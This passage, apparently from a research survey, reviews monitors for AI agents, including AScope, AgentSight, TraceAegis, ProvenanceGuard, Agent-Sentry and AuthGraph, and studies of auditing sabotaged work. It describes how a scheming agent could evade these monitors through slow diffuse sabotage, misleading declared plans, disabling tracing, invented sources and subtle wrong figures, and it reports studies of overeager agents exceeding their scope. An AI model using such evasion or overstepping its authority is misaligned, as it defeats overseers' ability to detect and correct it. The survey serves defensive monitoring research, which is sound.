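In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the agent-side and kernel records each contribute to detection. They ran an agent in 4,047 sessions, some with attacks. Each session had its own container, an isolated environment with its own processes, so every logged system call belonged to a known session. The agent-side record consisted of the prompt, the transcript and the descriptions of the available tools. They ran ten detectors on the agent-side record, the kernel record or both.

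The better record depended on the attack. These are average AUCs for three of the twelve kinds of attack, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Attack | Agent-side record | Kernel record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Planted references in material the agent retrieves | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulation of the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

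The copied credentials never appear in the transcript, and the planted references change only text and leave no distinctive system calls. When King and colleagues tested the detectors on kinds of attack that were not in their training data, seven of the ten did best with both the transcript and the kernel record. But the highest score, 0.922, came from a small language model given only the kernel record. Falco, a standard set of monitoring rules for Linux servers, scored 0.572.

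In all these attacks, the harm came from a tampered tool, planted content or a harmful user request, never from the agent's own aims. The detectors also relied on extreme values. On the kernel measurements most useful for detection, attack and harmless sessions had matching medians and differed mainly in their highest values. Sabotage made of a few ordinary writes, as in the backup case, might produce no extreme values. Some attacks, such as a tool that returns subtly altered results, leave no sign in either record.

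### How AScope joins the two logs

*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents AScope, first released as MAScope, which combines agent activity and system events in one graph. One set of loggers records tool calls and messages between agents, and another uses ETW or eBPF to record processes, files and network traffic.

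AScope matches the two logs by time and by identifiers that appear in both. Wei, Shen and colleagues list process IDs, file paths and network addresses as examples in *Poster*, a short description of the earlier version. In the leak case, the agent's log might show a call to the packing program on Friday at 14:02:10. If the kernel log shows process 4127 starting then with the same file names as arguments, AScope can connect the call to the process, and through it to the summary and the archive. Time alone would be unreliable on a machine where several agents work at once. Cai and colleagues score only the nodes and paths that AScope finally reports, so their tests do not measure how often the matching was correct.

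AScope turns each event into an edge with five fields: the layer it came from, the subject, the relation, the object and the time. An agent can call another agent, reply to one or start a process. A process can start another process, read or write a file, and send or receive data. Like NoDoze and Kairos, AScope has no relation for deleting a file.

A language model then reads the text attached to the events and lists sensitive items, such as passwords, contact details and system files. Each item has a base weight, which rises if the context contains warning signs such as an outside destination. The base weight is 0.96 for a password, 0.68 for contact details and 0.57 for network settings. Cai and colleagues rated sample records by hand and averaged the ratings to get these numbers.

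### Event risk and the path score

The risk of an event e is

w(e) = (sum of the sensitivities of its items) × α × (1 + β × u)

The value of α depends on the type of event. It is 0.31 for a message between agents, 0.57 for starting or ending a process, 0.79 for a file operation and 0.78 for a network operation. The value of u is 0 if the destination is on a list of trusted destinations and 1 otherwise, and β sets the size of the increase for untrusted destinations.

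Suppose the only sensitive item in the leak is a set of contact details, with no warning signs, and β is 1. Reading the customer table has a risk of 0.68 × 0.79 = 0.54. Sending the archive to an unknown address has a risk of 0.68 × 0.78 × 2 = 1.06. If the address belongs to a trusted contractor, the risk is 0.53.

An event without any sensitive items has a risk of 0, however much harm it does. The risk scores in the backup case would therefore depend on incidental details, such as whether the language model detected an email address in the redirected notices.

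AScope looks for paths of causally dependent events and scores each path by adding up its risks, with older events counting for less:

score = Σ γ^(t_m − t_i) × w(e_i)

The last event on the path happened at time t_m and event i at time t_i. The decay factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. Only the highest-scoring paths go on to the next stage.

The paper gives no value for γ. If it were 0.9 per time unit, an event 50 units old would keep 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of its weight. The choice of unit therefore matters as much as the choice of γ. With a unit of one day, Monday's read would keep 66% of its weight on Friday and add 0.35 to the score. With a unit of one hour, it would keep only about 0.004% of its weight.

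Decay limits the path score of a slow campaign, just as it limits a running total of evidence. If an agent takes a step with a risk of 1 every d units, the path score cannot exceed 1 / (1 − 0.9^d). This limit is 10 for a step every unit, about 1.5 for a step every 10 units and 1.005 for a step every 50, so at the slowest rate a hundred steps would score almost the same as one.

Setting γ to 1 would remove the limit, but then an honest agent's long paths would score highest because they contain more events. UNICORN partly solves this by preserving the weight of old patterns that are causally connected to recent activity. AScope reduces the weight of events on a path even though they are all connected in this way.

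Decay does limited damage because it affects only which paths AScope selects. Once AScope selects a path, the next stage can examine the early events in full. AScope might still select the leak because its last step has the highest risk. It would be more likely to miss a campaign whose last step looks harmless.

### The supervisor's three checks

A language model that Cai and colleagues call the supervisor examines each selected path for three kinds of violation:

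- **Intent consistency:** do the actions stay within the goals, resources and limits of the task?
- **Data-flow confidentiality:** does sensitive information reach an untrusted destination?
- **Control-flow integrity:** does something with low privileges gain control of something with higher privileges without authorization?

MAScope used a different third check, role compliance, which flagged agents that worked outside their assigned roles. For example, a data-fetching agent that ran scripts would fail this check.

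The confidentiality check could detect the leak if the address is unknown, but not if it belongs to a trusted contractor who should not have the customer data. The integrity check would probably detect neither the leak nor the backup case, because the agent already has the privileges it uses. Intent consistency is therefore the only remaining check for the backup case.

AScope derives the limits of the task from the user's request and the agent's declared plan. This is reasonable if the danger is a planted instruction that diverts an honest agent. But an untrusted agent can use its plan to influence the limits the supervisor enforces. If it says it will simplify backup settings and reduce unnecessary notices, all three changes may seem consistent with the task. AScope lets operators supply their own specification instead, which would be safer. ProvenanceGuard and Agent-Sentry also try to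 trace each action back to the user's request.

The supervisor would probably examine the three backup changes separately too, because they would lie on different paths.

### Ten attacks on teams of agents

Cai and colleagues built ten multi-agent scenarios that each included an attack. They marked 72 nodes and 23 complete paths as malicious. AScope found 55 of the nodes and wrongly flagged 2 others, for an F1 of 85.3%. It recovered 13 of the paths and reported 3 false ones, for an F1 of 66.7%.

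The method found at least one malicious path in all ten scenarios, but found every malicious path in only one scenario. Cai and colleagues explain that it may miss paths because it merges those that meet at the same node. An operator would therefore have had a starting point for each investigation, but would usually have had to reconstruct part of the attack.

They also compared AScope with other detectors and with versions of itself that lacked one component. The scores are for nodes:

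| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AScope | 85.3% | 96.5% | 76.4% |
| AScope without the supervisor's analysis | 78.3% | 90.9% | 72.0% |
| AScope without sensitive-item extraction | 62.0% | 55.9% | 70.9% |
| AScope without the graph | 21.9% | 23.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 35.8% | 43.1% | 30.6% |
| G-SafeGuard | 9.5% | 6.5% | 19.1% |

Another baseline, VanillaGPT, used the same supervisor model and policies on the raw logs, and scored exactly the same as AScope without the graph. The graph therefore matters far more than the supervisor, at least for locating the parts of an attack. The comparison with the last two methods is less informative because they were designed to judge text and messages between agents, while many of the malicious nodes were files, processes or network addresses.

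Sensitive-item extraction made a large difference even though it was not very accurate. With the best of the four language models tested, AScope found 54.4% of the sensitive items, and 72.5% of the items it listed were correct. Each missed item lowered an event's risk score.

All ten scenarios contained attacks, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms during honest work. Cai and colleagues got some indication by running AScope on 645 traces from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. AScope found 284 of the 288 successful attacks but flagged 22.7% of the other traces. AlignmentCheck, an existing detector, found the same number of attacks and flagged only 9.8% of the others. Some of AScope's false alarms may have been reactions to injections that were present but failed. Kernel records might have helped distinguish these from successful attacks, but AgentDojo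 has none, so this could not be tested.

Each of the ten scenarios had about 2,000 log entries. Building the graph took less than 20 milliseconds, but the rest of the analysis, done by a language model, took 52 to 197 seconds depending on the model. At the fastest speed, analyzing one day's logs from a host that records ten million events a day would take about three days. A company would have to discard most events first or run many analyses in parallel.

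Cai and colleagues describe four scenarios in detail, and each begins with an outside attacker, who uses a fake agent, a web page, a job application or a prompt file. Even in the scenario from the "rogue agent" category, the attacker's file misleads agents that otherwise behave properly. Tracing back from the damage therefore leads to a planted instruction, which would not exist if an agent had acted on its own aim.

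### AgentSight, SentinelAgent and TraceAegis

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also links an agent's messages to system events, but it collects both from outside the agent. It uses eBPF to read the messages between the agent and its model inside the encryption library, where they are unencrypted. It also records what the agent's processes do, including any programs they start.

AgentSight connects a model's reply to a system event in three ways: the event comes from a process descended from the agent, it follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, or it involves a file name, web address or command that appeared in the reply. A second language model then checks the combined record for actions that do not fit the stated goal.

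This works well for immediate effects. But in the backup case, the backup service might delete the expired copies several days after the agent shortened the retention period. The service is not a descendant of the agent, so AgentSight's filter would leave the deletion out. AgentSight would still record the change to the retention setting, but an analyst would have to know what that setting controls.

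*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, uses only application-level traces. It builds a graph whose nodes are agents and tools and whose edges are messages and tool calls. Language models check individual nodes and edges for signs of manipulation. The software also compares paths through the graph with a library of possible attacks, which a language model drafts and security experts revise. If a path matches an attack but every step on it looks normal, the software repeats the checks with a stricter setting and then refers the case to a person.

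In one test, an attack on an email assistant followed the same route through the graph as a legitimate reply. SentinelAgent had to examine message contents and tool-call arguments to tell the attack from the reply. A leak to a regular contractor raises the same problem, because ordinary deliveries to that contractor pass through the same agents and tools.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns normal patterns instead of drafting attacks in advance. It reads tool calls and results recorded at a gateway, a program that handles all the agent's tool traffic, and needs no access to the agent's reasoning. It first learns which tools normally follow which, and breaks long sequences into short units. A language model then summarizes the conditions under which each unit occurs. For a clinic's agent, one rule might be that knee or arm pain leads to a referral to orthopedics. TraceAegis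 flags a new trace if the tools appear in an unfamiliar order, or if the order is familiar but the conditions do not hold, as when foot pain leads to a referral to an ear specialist.

The second check could help in the leak case. If a contractor normally receives price lists, a learned rule might flag a delivery of customer records even though the sequence of tools is the same. But TraceAegis checks one trace at a time, so it would need access to the archive's contents or a single trace covering both Monday's and Friday's work. It also never removes a learned relation between tools, so if the training traces contain sabotage, the order of its steps will remain acceptable after later training.

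| System | Records it uses | Test | Result | Source of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Intercepted model traffic and kernel events | Three case studies | Flagged one injection and found two performance problems; average slowdown 2.9% | Outside input in the security test |
| SentinelAgent | Application-level traces | Two systems of several agents | Detected the staged attacks; no detection rates | Outside input |
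| TraceAegis | Tool calls and results at a gateway | Two simulated agents and a company's security exercise | Best F1 of 0.965 and 0.936 for the agents; 132 of 140 altered sequences in the exercise | Abnormal user tasks or tool responses |

Of the three, only TraceAegis had enough test cases for meaningful rates. In its best result for the clinic agent, it found 289 of 300 abnormal traces. The reported precision and accuracy imply about 10 false alarms in 300 normal traces, a false-positive rate of roughly 3%. If sabotage were rare, false alarms at that rate would overwhelm analysts. The simulated agents also followed fixed workflows, and TraceAegis would have to learn far more legitimate sequences for an agent that does many kinds of work.

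### Evidence from distant steps

A language model can also learn which distant steps belong together. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *TRACE* that evidence of harm in a long agent trace may be sparse, appear long before its consequences, or consist of steps that are harmful only in combination. Evidence of diffuse sabotage can have all three properties.

TRACE processes the trace twice. First, a model called the compressor receives the whole trace followed by 16 trainable inputs. Each input can draw on any part of the trace through attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate one position in a text to another. The compressor produces 16 lists of numbers that summarize the evidence. Another model, the reader, then receives this summary along with the whole trace, because the summary loses details, and estimates the probability that the trace is unsafe.

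This method has no fixed penalty for age, unlike AScope's path score. It also differs from MAGE, an earlier detector that updates a short written memory as the agent works. MAGE selects what to keep before it is clear what will matter, so it may lose an early clue, as ANCHOR's case file may.

Hong and colleagues tested TRACE with four language models on three benchmarks, and it had the highest accuracy in every combination. On the ASSEBench benchmark, it found between 85% and 89% of the unsafe traces, while MAGE found between 70% and 81%. On a test with increasingly long inputs, MAGE's safety rate fell from 78% to 55%, while TRACE's fell from 79% to 76%. TRACE's advantage over ordinary training was small on the benchmark with shorter traces, which supports the explanation that TRACE helps by connecting evidence that is far apart in a trace.

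The training labels record whether a trace is unsafe, but not whether the harm came from outside input or was intended by the agent. High scores on these benchmarks therefore do not show that TRACE can detect an agent's own sabotage. TRACE also requires the whole trace to fit into the model's input, which may be possible for a task with a few hundred steps but not for a month of an agent's work. An operator would have to shorten the longer trace first, and might remove the clues that the compressor was meant to find.

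A different system from 2026, by Mittapalli and colleagues, is also called TRACE. According to King and colleagues, it sorts, inspects and judges parts of a long trace in a loop. Mittapalli and colleagues tested it on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that gives a model a hidden harmful task along with its ordinary one. Such a task is closer to an agent's own sabotage than a planted web page is, although the harmful aim still comes from the test's instructions.

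People may also need help reading long traces when there has been no attack. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a graph that groups evidence from a trace into behaviors and links each one to its source, to show users which decisions an agent made on its own and which of these they should check. In tests on software tasks with eight language models, the graph helped the models find such decisions and the evidence for them in most settings. In the backup case, it might highlight the shorter retention period as an important decision without anyone having to establish whether the agent meant harm.

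### Which records the agent writes itself

Most of these systems are designed for an agent that may be the victim of an attack, so they can usually rely on its account of what it was doing. When the agent itself is untrusted, an analyst has to consider both who wrote a record's content and who captured the record.

| Record | Who determines the content | Who captures it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan, explanations and final report | The agent | Usually the agent's own software |
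| Model replies intercepted by AgentSight | The agent's model | A separate monitor |
| Tool calls and results at a gateway | The agent writes the calls and the tools write the results | The gateway |
| System calls | The agent's programs make them and the kernel carries them out | The kernel or a tracing program |
| A contractor's receipt or a test restore of a backup | Another person or system | That person or system |

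AgentSight intercepts an agent's messages to its model, so the agent cannot leave one out of the log, but the messages may still be false. If the model replies that a change will save money, the monitor has good evidence that the model gave this reason, but none that the reason is honest.

Tool results can contain text that the agent wrote, so they are sometimes less independent than they look. If an agent writes a summary on Monday and reads it on Friday, the gateway records the agent's own words as a tool result. Tracing forward from the agent in a provenance graph shows which files it has influenced, and a supervisor could give less weight to an explanation supported only by those files. Other people's files would remain more useful as evidence, unless the agent had supplied the information in them.

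Independent capture also depends on permissions. Zheng and colleagues describe the boundaries that AgentSight watches as tamper-proof, but an agent with administrator rights might be able to stop AgentSight. King and colleagues ran their tracing program inside the agent's container, where a malicious agent could in principle interfere with it. The attempt would appear in the log, but their detectors do not check for it. In their work on SentinelAgent, He and colleagues assume that the system and the infrastructure it runs on are not compromised.

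Kernel logs are incomplete even when nobody tampers with them. If the agent changes the retention period through a cloud provider's website, the kernel log on the agent's machine records only a connection to the provider. The provider's audit log would show the new setting, unless the agent also administers the cloud account and has reduced that logging.

An operator with both the agent's own reports and independent records can check them for contradictions. If an agent reports that it only compiled a program, but the kernel log shows one of its processes sending a customer file to an outside address, the operator has a strong reason to investigate. Small discrepancies are less informative, because a compiler or installer may legitimately do things that the agent never mentioned.

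In the leak and backup cases, however, the records may agree completely. The agent could report that it sent an archive to a contractor or shortened the retention period, and the kernel log would match. Linking the records can expose a false account of what an agent did, but it may not reveal why the agent did it.

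## Checking whether each action traces back to the user's request

An operator who cannot tell why an agent acted can still check whether the user's request justified the action. Backward tracing finds what influenced an action but doesn't show what authorized it. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The tool's result influences the payment, but the authority to pay comes from the user.

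*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) tested a score used to detect prompt injection. The score compares how much the user's request and outside material each contribute to an action. In 24 cases, the researchers moved a value that the action needed, such as an account number, from the request to a legitimate tool's result. The action was the same and still authorized, but its score shifted toward indicating an attack in every case. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than switching to an unauthorized action did.

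The justification also has to exist before the agent acts. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should issue a refund only after establishing, among other things, that the charge is a duplicate. An agent that skips this check may still refund the right charge, but nothing in its trace supported the refund when it acted.

### ProvenanceGuard's three checks

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, describe ProvenanceGuard, which checks tool calls before they run. It ignores tools that only read information and examines those that change something, such as sending an email or editing a file. A language model carries out three checks in order, and the software blocks the call at the first failure:

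1. Is the tool relevant to a subtask of the request? If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends him money fails.
2. Can each parameter be derived from the request or from earlier results? An amount of $300 fails if the user wrote $30. An amount of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.
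3. Is this the only supported reading of the request? If the user says to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it or decline it, so it should ask.

An action with tool t and parameters a passes the third check only if no different action (t′, a′) would pass the first two checks for the same subtask. The language model does not see the proposed action during this check, which makes it less likely to rationalize the agent's choice.

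The formal definition of the first check requires the subtask to contribute to the user's request. However, the software takes the subtask from the agent's own plan and checks only whether the tool suits it. The paper acknowledges that an action can therefore pass when the plan itself is wrong. This matters when the agent is untrusted. AScope's intent check has a similar weakness.

### Tests on 11 models

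The researchers ran ProvenanceGuard with 11 language models on traces from two benchmarks. They compared it with a prompt that simply asked whether an action was misaligned, and with a single prompt that asked about all three kinds of justification at once. These are averages over the models:

| Measure | Simple prompt | Single provenance prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned traces missed, Agent-SafetyBench (148 traces) | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
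| Misaligned traces missed, WorkBench (62) | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Aligned traces stopped, Agent-SafetyBench (34) | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful traces stopped, WorkBench (326) | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

Most of the improvement in detection came from simply asking about sources. Separating the checks helped most on Agent-SafetyBench, where the researchers had chosen cases with incomplete requests, the problem that the third check looks for. On WorkBench, two of the stronger models did worse with ProvenanceGuard than with the simple prompt. GPT-5, for example, missed 7.4% of the misaligned traces with ProvenanceGuard and 2.3% with the simple prompt. ProvenanceGuard stopped more aligned traces on Agent-SafetyBench. The increase was not statistically significant, but 34 traces are too few to rule out a real increase.

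In the work of She and colleagues, "misaligned" means that an agent misunderstood the user or made an unjustified assumption. They explicitly set malicious behavior aside. The benchmarks didn't include agents' plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed a plan from each action. The agents therefore had no chance to write misleading plans. The traces averaged about two steps, so the results provide little evidence about harm spread over a month of work.

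### Agent-Sentry's learned limits

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense against prompt injection that learns which combinations of actions and sources are normal. For every argument of a tool call, the agent reports which earlier step supplied the value and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. The software turns these reports into a graph and separates trusted tools, such as a contact list, from untrusted ones, such as incoming email.

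One of its measures counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to a value:

- If the value came from the user's request or a trusted tool, the depth is 0.
- If it came from an untrusted retrieval, the depth is 1 plus the greatest depth among that retrieval's own arguments.

An address in an email has a depth of 1. If the email contains a link and the agent finds the address on the linked page, the depth is 2, which the paper treats as a sign of an injection passed through several sources. A value that the model made up has no source, so its depth is 0, the same as a value from the user. Other measures can catch made-up values by counting sensitive values that the agent generated or that do not appear in the request.

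A classifier combines 17 such measures into a probability that the call is malicious. It allows calls below 0.33, blocks those at 0.66 or above, and passes the rest to a second stage. That stage allows familiar recipients, account numbers and similar values if they come from trusted sources. A language model compares any remaining calls with the user's request.

Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs on 5,380 traces that the researchers generated, and only 3.1% of decisions needed the language model. On the original tasks from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, the same classifier blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. Many of these tasks involve requests such as "read this file and pay the bill", so every important value comes from an untrusted file and harmless runs resemble injection attacks.

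The paper's abstract gives better figures for these two benchmarks, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless runs allowed. Those figures come from a version with hand-written detectors that the researchers fitted and tested on the same traces. When they tested that version on separate traces, it blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless runs.

### Comparing what happened with what the request allows

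*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, a system that builds two graphs. A planning model that sees only the user's request and the list of available tools writes the first, which lists the tools the task should need and where each important value may come from. The second graph records what the agent did, and a checker compares the two.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. A hotel listing contains a planted flight code, and the agent uses it. Booking a flight is part of the task, so a check of tool names finds nothing wrong. But the first graph requires flight codes to come from the flight search, and the planted code does not appear in those results.

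On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 40% to 1%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell only from 79% to 76%. Without AuthGraph's check on where values came from, 18% of attacks succeeded. Tasks took 1.87 times as long with AuthGraph as with no defense.

The separate plan has a clear advantage over ProvenanceGuard when the agent is untrusted, because the agent cannot influence the plan. Requests such as "reply to urgent emails" are an exception, because the planner has to see what the agent found before it can finish the plan. If the agent wrote any of that material, it could influence the plan. The planner should also be a different model from the agent, since two copies of the same model might share a harmful disposition.

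### Where the address came from in the leak case

Suppose that on Friday the user asked the agent to send this week's price lists to a contractor. If the outside address appears neither in the request nor in anything the agent has read, the address should fail ProvenanceGuard's second check. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a similar approach that labels each argument as coming from the user, a named tool or the model. An address labeled "model" would stand out even if every program and file involved were familiar.

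Checking an action's sources improves on scoring by rarity. NoDoze would give the first delivery to any new contractor the same score as a leak to a stranger. A source check can distinguish the two, because the contractor's address would normally be in the request or the company's records.

An address that does have a source is harder to judge. ProvenanceGuard accepts evidence from any earlier tool result, so an address in an unrelated file might count. AuthGraph could require the address to come from the contractor directory. *ToolFence* accepts a tool's result as support only if the user asked the agent to get the value there. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a similarly strict approach, which reviews actions that originate in a tool's output but does not treat that origin as permission. All of these methods would need to ignore text that the agent wrote itself.

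If the archive goes to a regular contractor who should not have the customer data, the address still has a legitimate source, so the decision depends on whether the request covers the archive's contents. A request for price lists does not cover a customer summary, and a checker could find the summary's name among the arguments of the packing command. If the request was to send "the usual files", it would be unclear whether the summary was covered.

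### When the harmful aim starts in the model

Agent-Sentry and AuthGraph are built to catch planted text that misleads an otherwise honest model. Sequeira and colleagues reason that an injected action always has at least one argument that came from an untrusted tool. But a model with a harmful aim of its own could take every argument from trusted sources and still do harm by choosing among them, for example by sending a file to the wrong one of two legitimate contractors.

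AuthGraph's published instructions for its checker have the same limitation. When a value should come from a tool's result but a text search does not find it there, a language model decides whether to accept it. The model may reject the value only if it can quote an injected sentence that demands that value. It may not treat a missing source as evidence of an injection, or judge whether the value serves the user's goal. These rules make sense for avoiding false alarms about honest agents. Read literally, though, they would require the checker to accept an address the agent had invented, because there would be no injected sentence to quote.

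Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent to report its sources. If the agent says it copied a value from a trusted file, the software can look for the value there, but it is harder to verify that the agent derived a value from the file by reasoning. According to the paper, such checks reduce the reliance on self-reporting but don't remove it.

Some of the protection applies whether a harmful aim comes from an injection or from the model itself. In one AuthGraph test, the user asked the agent to buy a watch, and an injection contained an instruction to change the account password. The checker blocked the change because it had nothing to do with buying a watch, and the same reasoning would apply if the model had attempted the change without an injection. These defenses could therefore confine an untrusted agent to tools that suit its task. The harm it could do with those tools depends largely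 on how broad the task is. None of the three evaluations included a model with its own harmful aim.

### A broad request in the backup case

Suppose the request in the backup case was to reduce storage costs and cut down on unnecessary notices. All three changes fit that request.

The new retention period, say seven days, would not appear in the request. AuthGraph's planner can mark such a value as one the user left to the agent, and the checker then skips it. ProvenanceGuard might block the change, because there are many other ways to save space and the request does not specify one, but it would block an honest agent's choice for the same reason. Ambiguous requests are outside Agent-Sentry's stated scope. All three systems also evaluate calls by their tools and sources, so none of them would detect the combined effect of the changes on the company's ability to recover.

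Honest agents often overstep when requests are vague, which makes sabotage harder to recognize. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 2,208 versions of maintenance requests. When the request named the exact target, the agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest targets, this fell to 8.6%. The agents overreached most on shared infrastructure tasks, such as shortening a log's retention period or silencing an alert, where they exceeded the authorized scope in 77.2% of runs. The models were smaller or older than today's best, so current rates may differ.

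*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to tidy a folder that held some junk files and the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the credentials. An operator who found the old archive missing in the backup case would also have to consider that the agent might have been overeager rather than malicious.

### What narrower requests add and cost

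A request can also state its limits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, studied the language models that approve or block agents' actions in three coding products. They recorded actions that the agents proposed during maintenance tasks, then had the models judge the same actions again, with and without a statement of scope. One statement allowed the agent to delete only files in the development area that belonged to a particular user and project.

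| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With scope statement | Authorized actions blocked: original request | With scope statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The checkers lacked information more than ability. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that were not in the request or the results of earlier tool calls. Using stronger models as checkers did not reliably help. When the agents repeated the tasks with the statements included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

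Clear limits also make a violation stronger evidence of sabotage. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of test scenarios when the scope was not stated and in none of the same scenarios when it was. Suppose a saboteur would overstep in half its tasks. If honest agents overstep in 17.1% of theirs, a single violation adds ln(0.5 / 0.171), or about 1.1 nats, of evidence for sabotage. If stating the scope clearly reduces the rate for honest agents to 1%, the same violation adds about 3.9 nats. A careful saboteur might stay within the stated limits, but that would restrict the harm it could do.

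A checker may not enforce a rule it has been given. In one run with scope statements, Codex's checker rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorized but approved 16 of them. For 15 of the 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. Diffuse sabotage consists of steps that fit this description, so a checker that approves small violations one at a time could approve a whole campaign.

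For the backup case, a statement might require the agent to keep at least 30 days of backups, delete no archives and leave failure notices alone. Each of the agent's changes would then break a rule, so no one would have to recognize their combined effect. But whoever writes the statement has to know that these settings matter. Yang and colleagues took their statements from the benchmark's correct answers, so the statements were complete. The researchers did not test partial or incorrect statements, or measure how much work it would take to write complete ones and keep them up to date.

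Narrow requests also give up some of the benefit of using an agent, which may find savings that nobody thought to ask for. The agent could ask permission whenever the request is unclear, but answering takes people's time. ProvenanceGuard interrupted 13% of successful tasks on WorkBench. At that rate, 1,000 successful tasks would produce about 130 questions, which would take more than four hours to answer at two minutes each.

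A compromise that takes less work would be to write standing rules only for the few areas where mistakes are hardest to undo, such as backups, logging and outgoing data, and leave other requests broad. People would have to write and approve these rules, because an untrusted agent could draft them to leave room for its own plans. The rules would not cover harm in the content of permitted work, such as a subtle error in a report.

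## Sabotage that leaves no distinctive causal trail

A report with a subtle error can come from the same sequence of events as a correct one. Suppose the agent in the leak case is asked to calculate what share of customers left last quarter. It reads the customer table and writes a summary that gives 4%, when the true figure is 6%. The provenance graph has an arrow from the table to the agent and another from the agent to the summary, as it would if the figure were right. The user asked for the analysis, so a check of each action against the request finds nothing wrong, and the log lacks the one anomalous event that NoDoze requires.

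### Checking the work itself

Auditors can still miss harm of this kind when they have a much fuller record than a kernel log. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human researcher carried out ten new experiments honestly and also produced 12 sabotaged versions. The 25 auditors received the final report, the code, the results and a log of file changes and terminal commands. They had 90 minutes per audit and could rerun the code. Their suspicions had an AUC of 0.59, not significantly better than chance, and 16 of the 33 planted flaws were not found by any auditor. The language model Claude Fable 5.1 reached an AUC of 0.73, although it could not run anything. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of projects contained sabotage, about 1.6% of the human audits that leaned toward sabotage would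 be right.

Another study found a much larger benefit from detailed records. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether auditors could find four known kinds of flaw, including test data mixed into the training data, in projects by automated research systems. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), accuracy was 53.7% with the finished paper alone and 81.5% with material from the research process as well. Half the projects contained the flaw in question, so guessing would have scored 50%. The saboteur in Shenoy and colleagues' study could choose any flaw, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

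When the harm is in the content of an agent's work, the best response is to test the work itself. Dong (2026) compared several ways of doing this in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, using 74 small scientific results, each in a correct and a faulty version. In 49 of the faulty versions, the report, the results file and the run log disagreed somewhere. In the other 25, all three contained the same wrong number.

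One check, which resembled a provenance graph with meaning attached to its nodes, required a report to cite the file and passage behind every number, and software compared each number with the cited passage. It flagged all 49 inconsistent versions and none of the 25 consistent ones. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) draws the same distinction for agents' memories: provenance can establish who supplied a claim and what evidence supports it, but not whether the claim is true.

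A language model did better on the consistent errors, flagging 23 of 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. It also flagged 12 of the 74 correct versions, but 8 of those had defects that Dong had introduced by accident. Rerunning each program and comparing its output with the report missed four faults, all in results so close to zero that the error fell within the tolerance.

Dong's programs were correct, and only the reported results were wrong. If an agent's error is in the program itself, rerunning it gives the same wrong answer, so finding the error requires reading the code or doing the calculation independently. In a separate test on scientific code, a single reading by Dong's auditor flagged 62% of defective programs and 20% of correct ones. In *ResearchArena*, a study cited by Shenoy and colleagues, monitors detected more sabotage when they could run and probe what an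 agent had produced, but they still missed some.

For the customer figure, a model from another developer could recalculate the share from the original table. It would need to know what the 4% is meant to measure, so the graph should attach a definition to the summary, such as "customers with an active contract on 1 July who had none on 30 September". The company should supply the definition, because the agent could choose one that made 4% correct. Vague definitions also make ordinary errors hard to find. In Dong's tests on general-purpose code, three families of model auditors all missed the same 57 faulty programs. Two model raters judged that 44 of these involved behavior the specification had not settled.

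Independent calculation is too expensive to apply to everything, but a company can check a random sample. If it checks a share s of reports, each check finds a flaw with probability r, and the agent produces k flawed reports, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − s × r)^k

With s at 10% and r at 60%, the chance is 84% for 30 flawed reports but only 6% for one. The company therefore needs to check every report that could do serious damage on its own. The agent also must not know which of the other reports the company will check.

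### Linking changes by what they affect

The log of the backup case contains the harmful actions, but nothing in it links them. In Li and colleagues' definition, an event causally depends on an earlier one if it starts where the earlier one ended. Formally, for an event from u₁ to v₁ at time t₁ and another from u₂ to v₂ at time t₂, the second depends on the first if v₁ = u₂ and t₁ < t₂.

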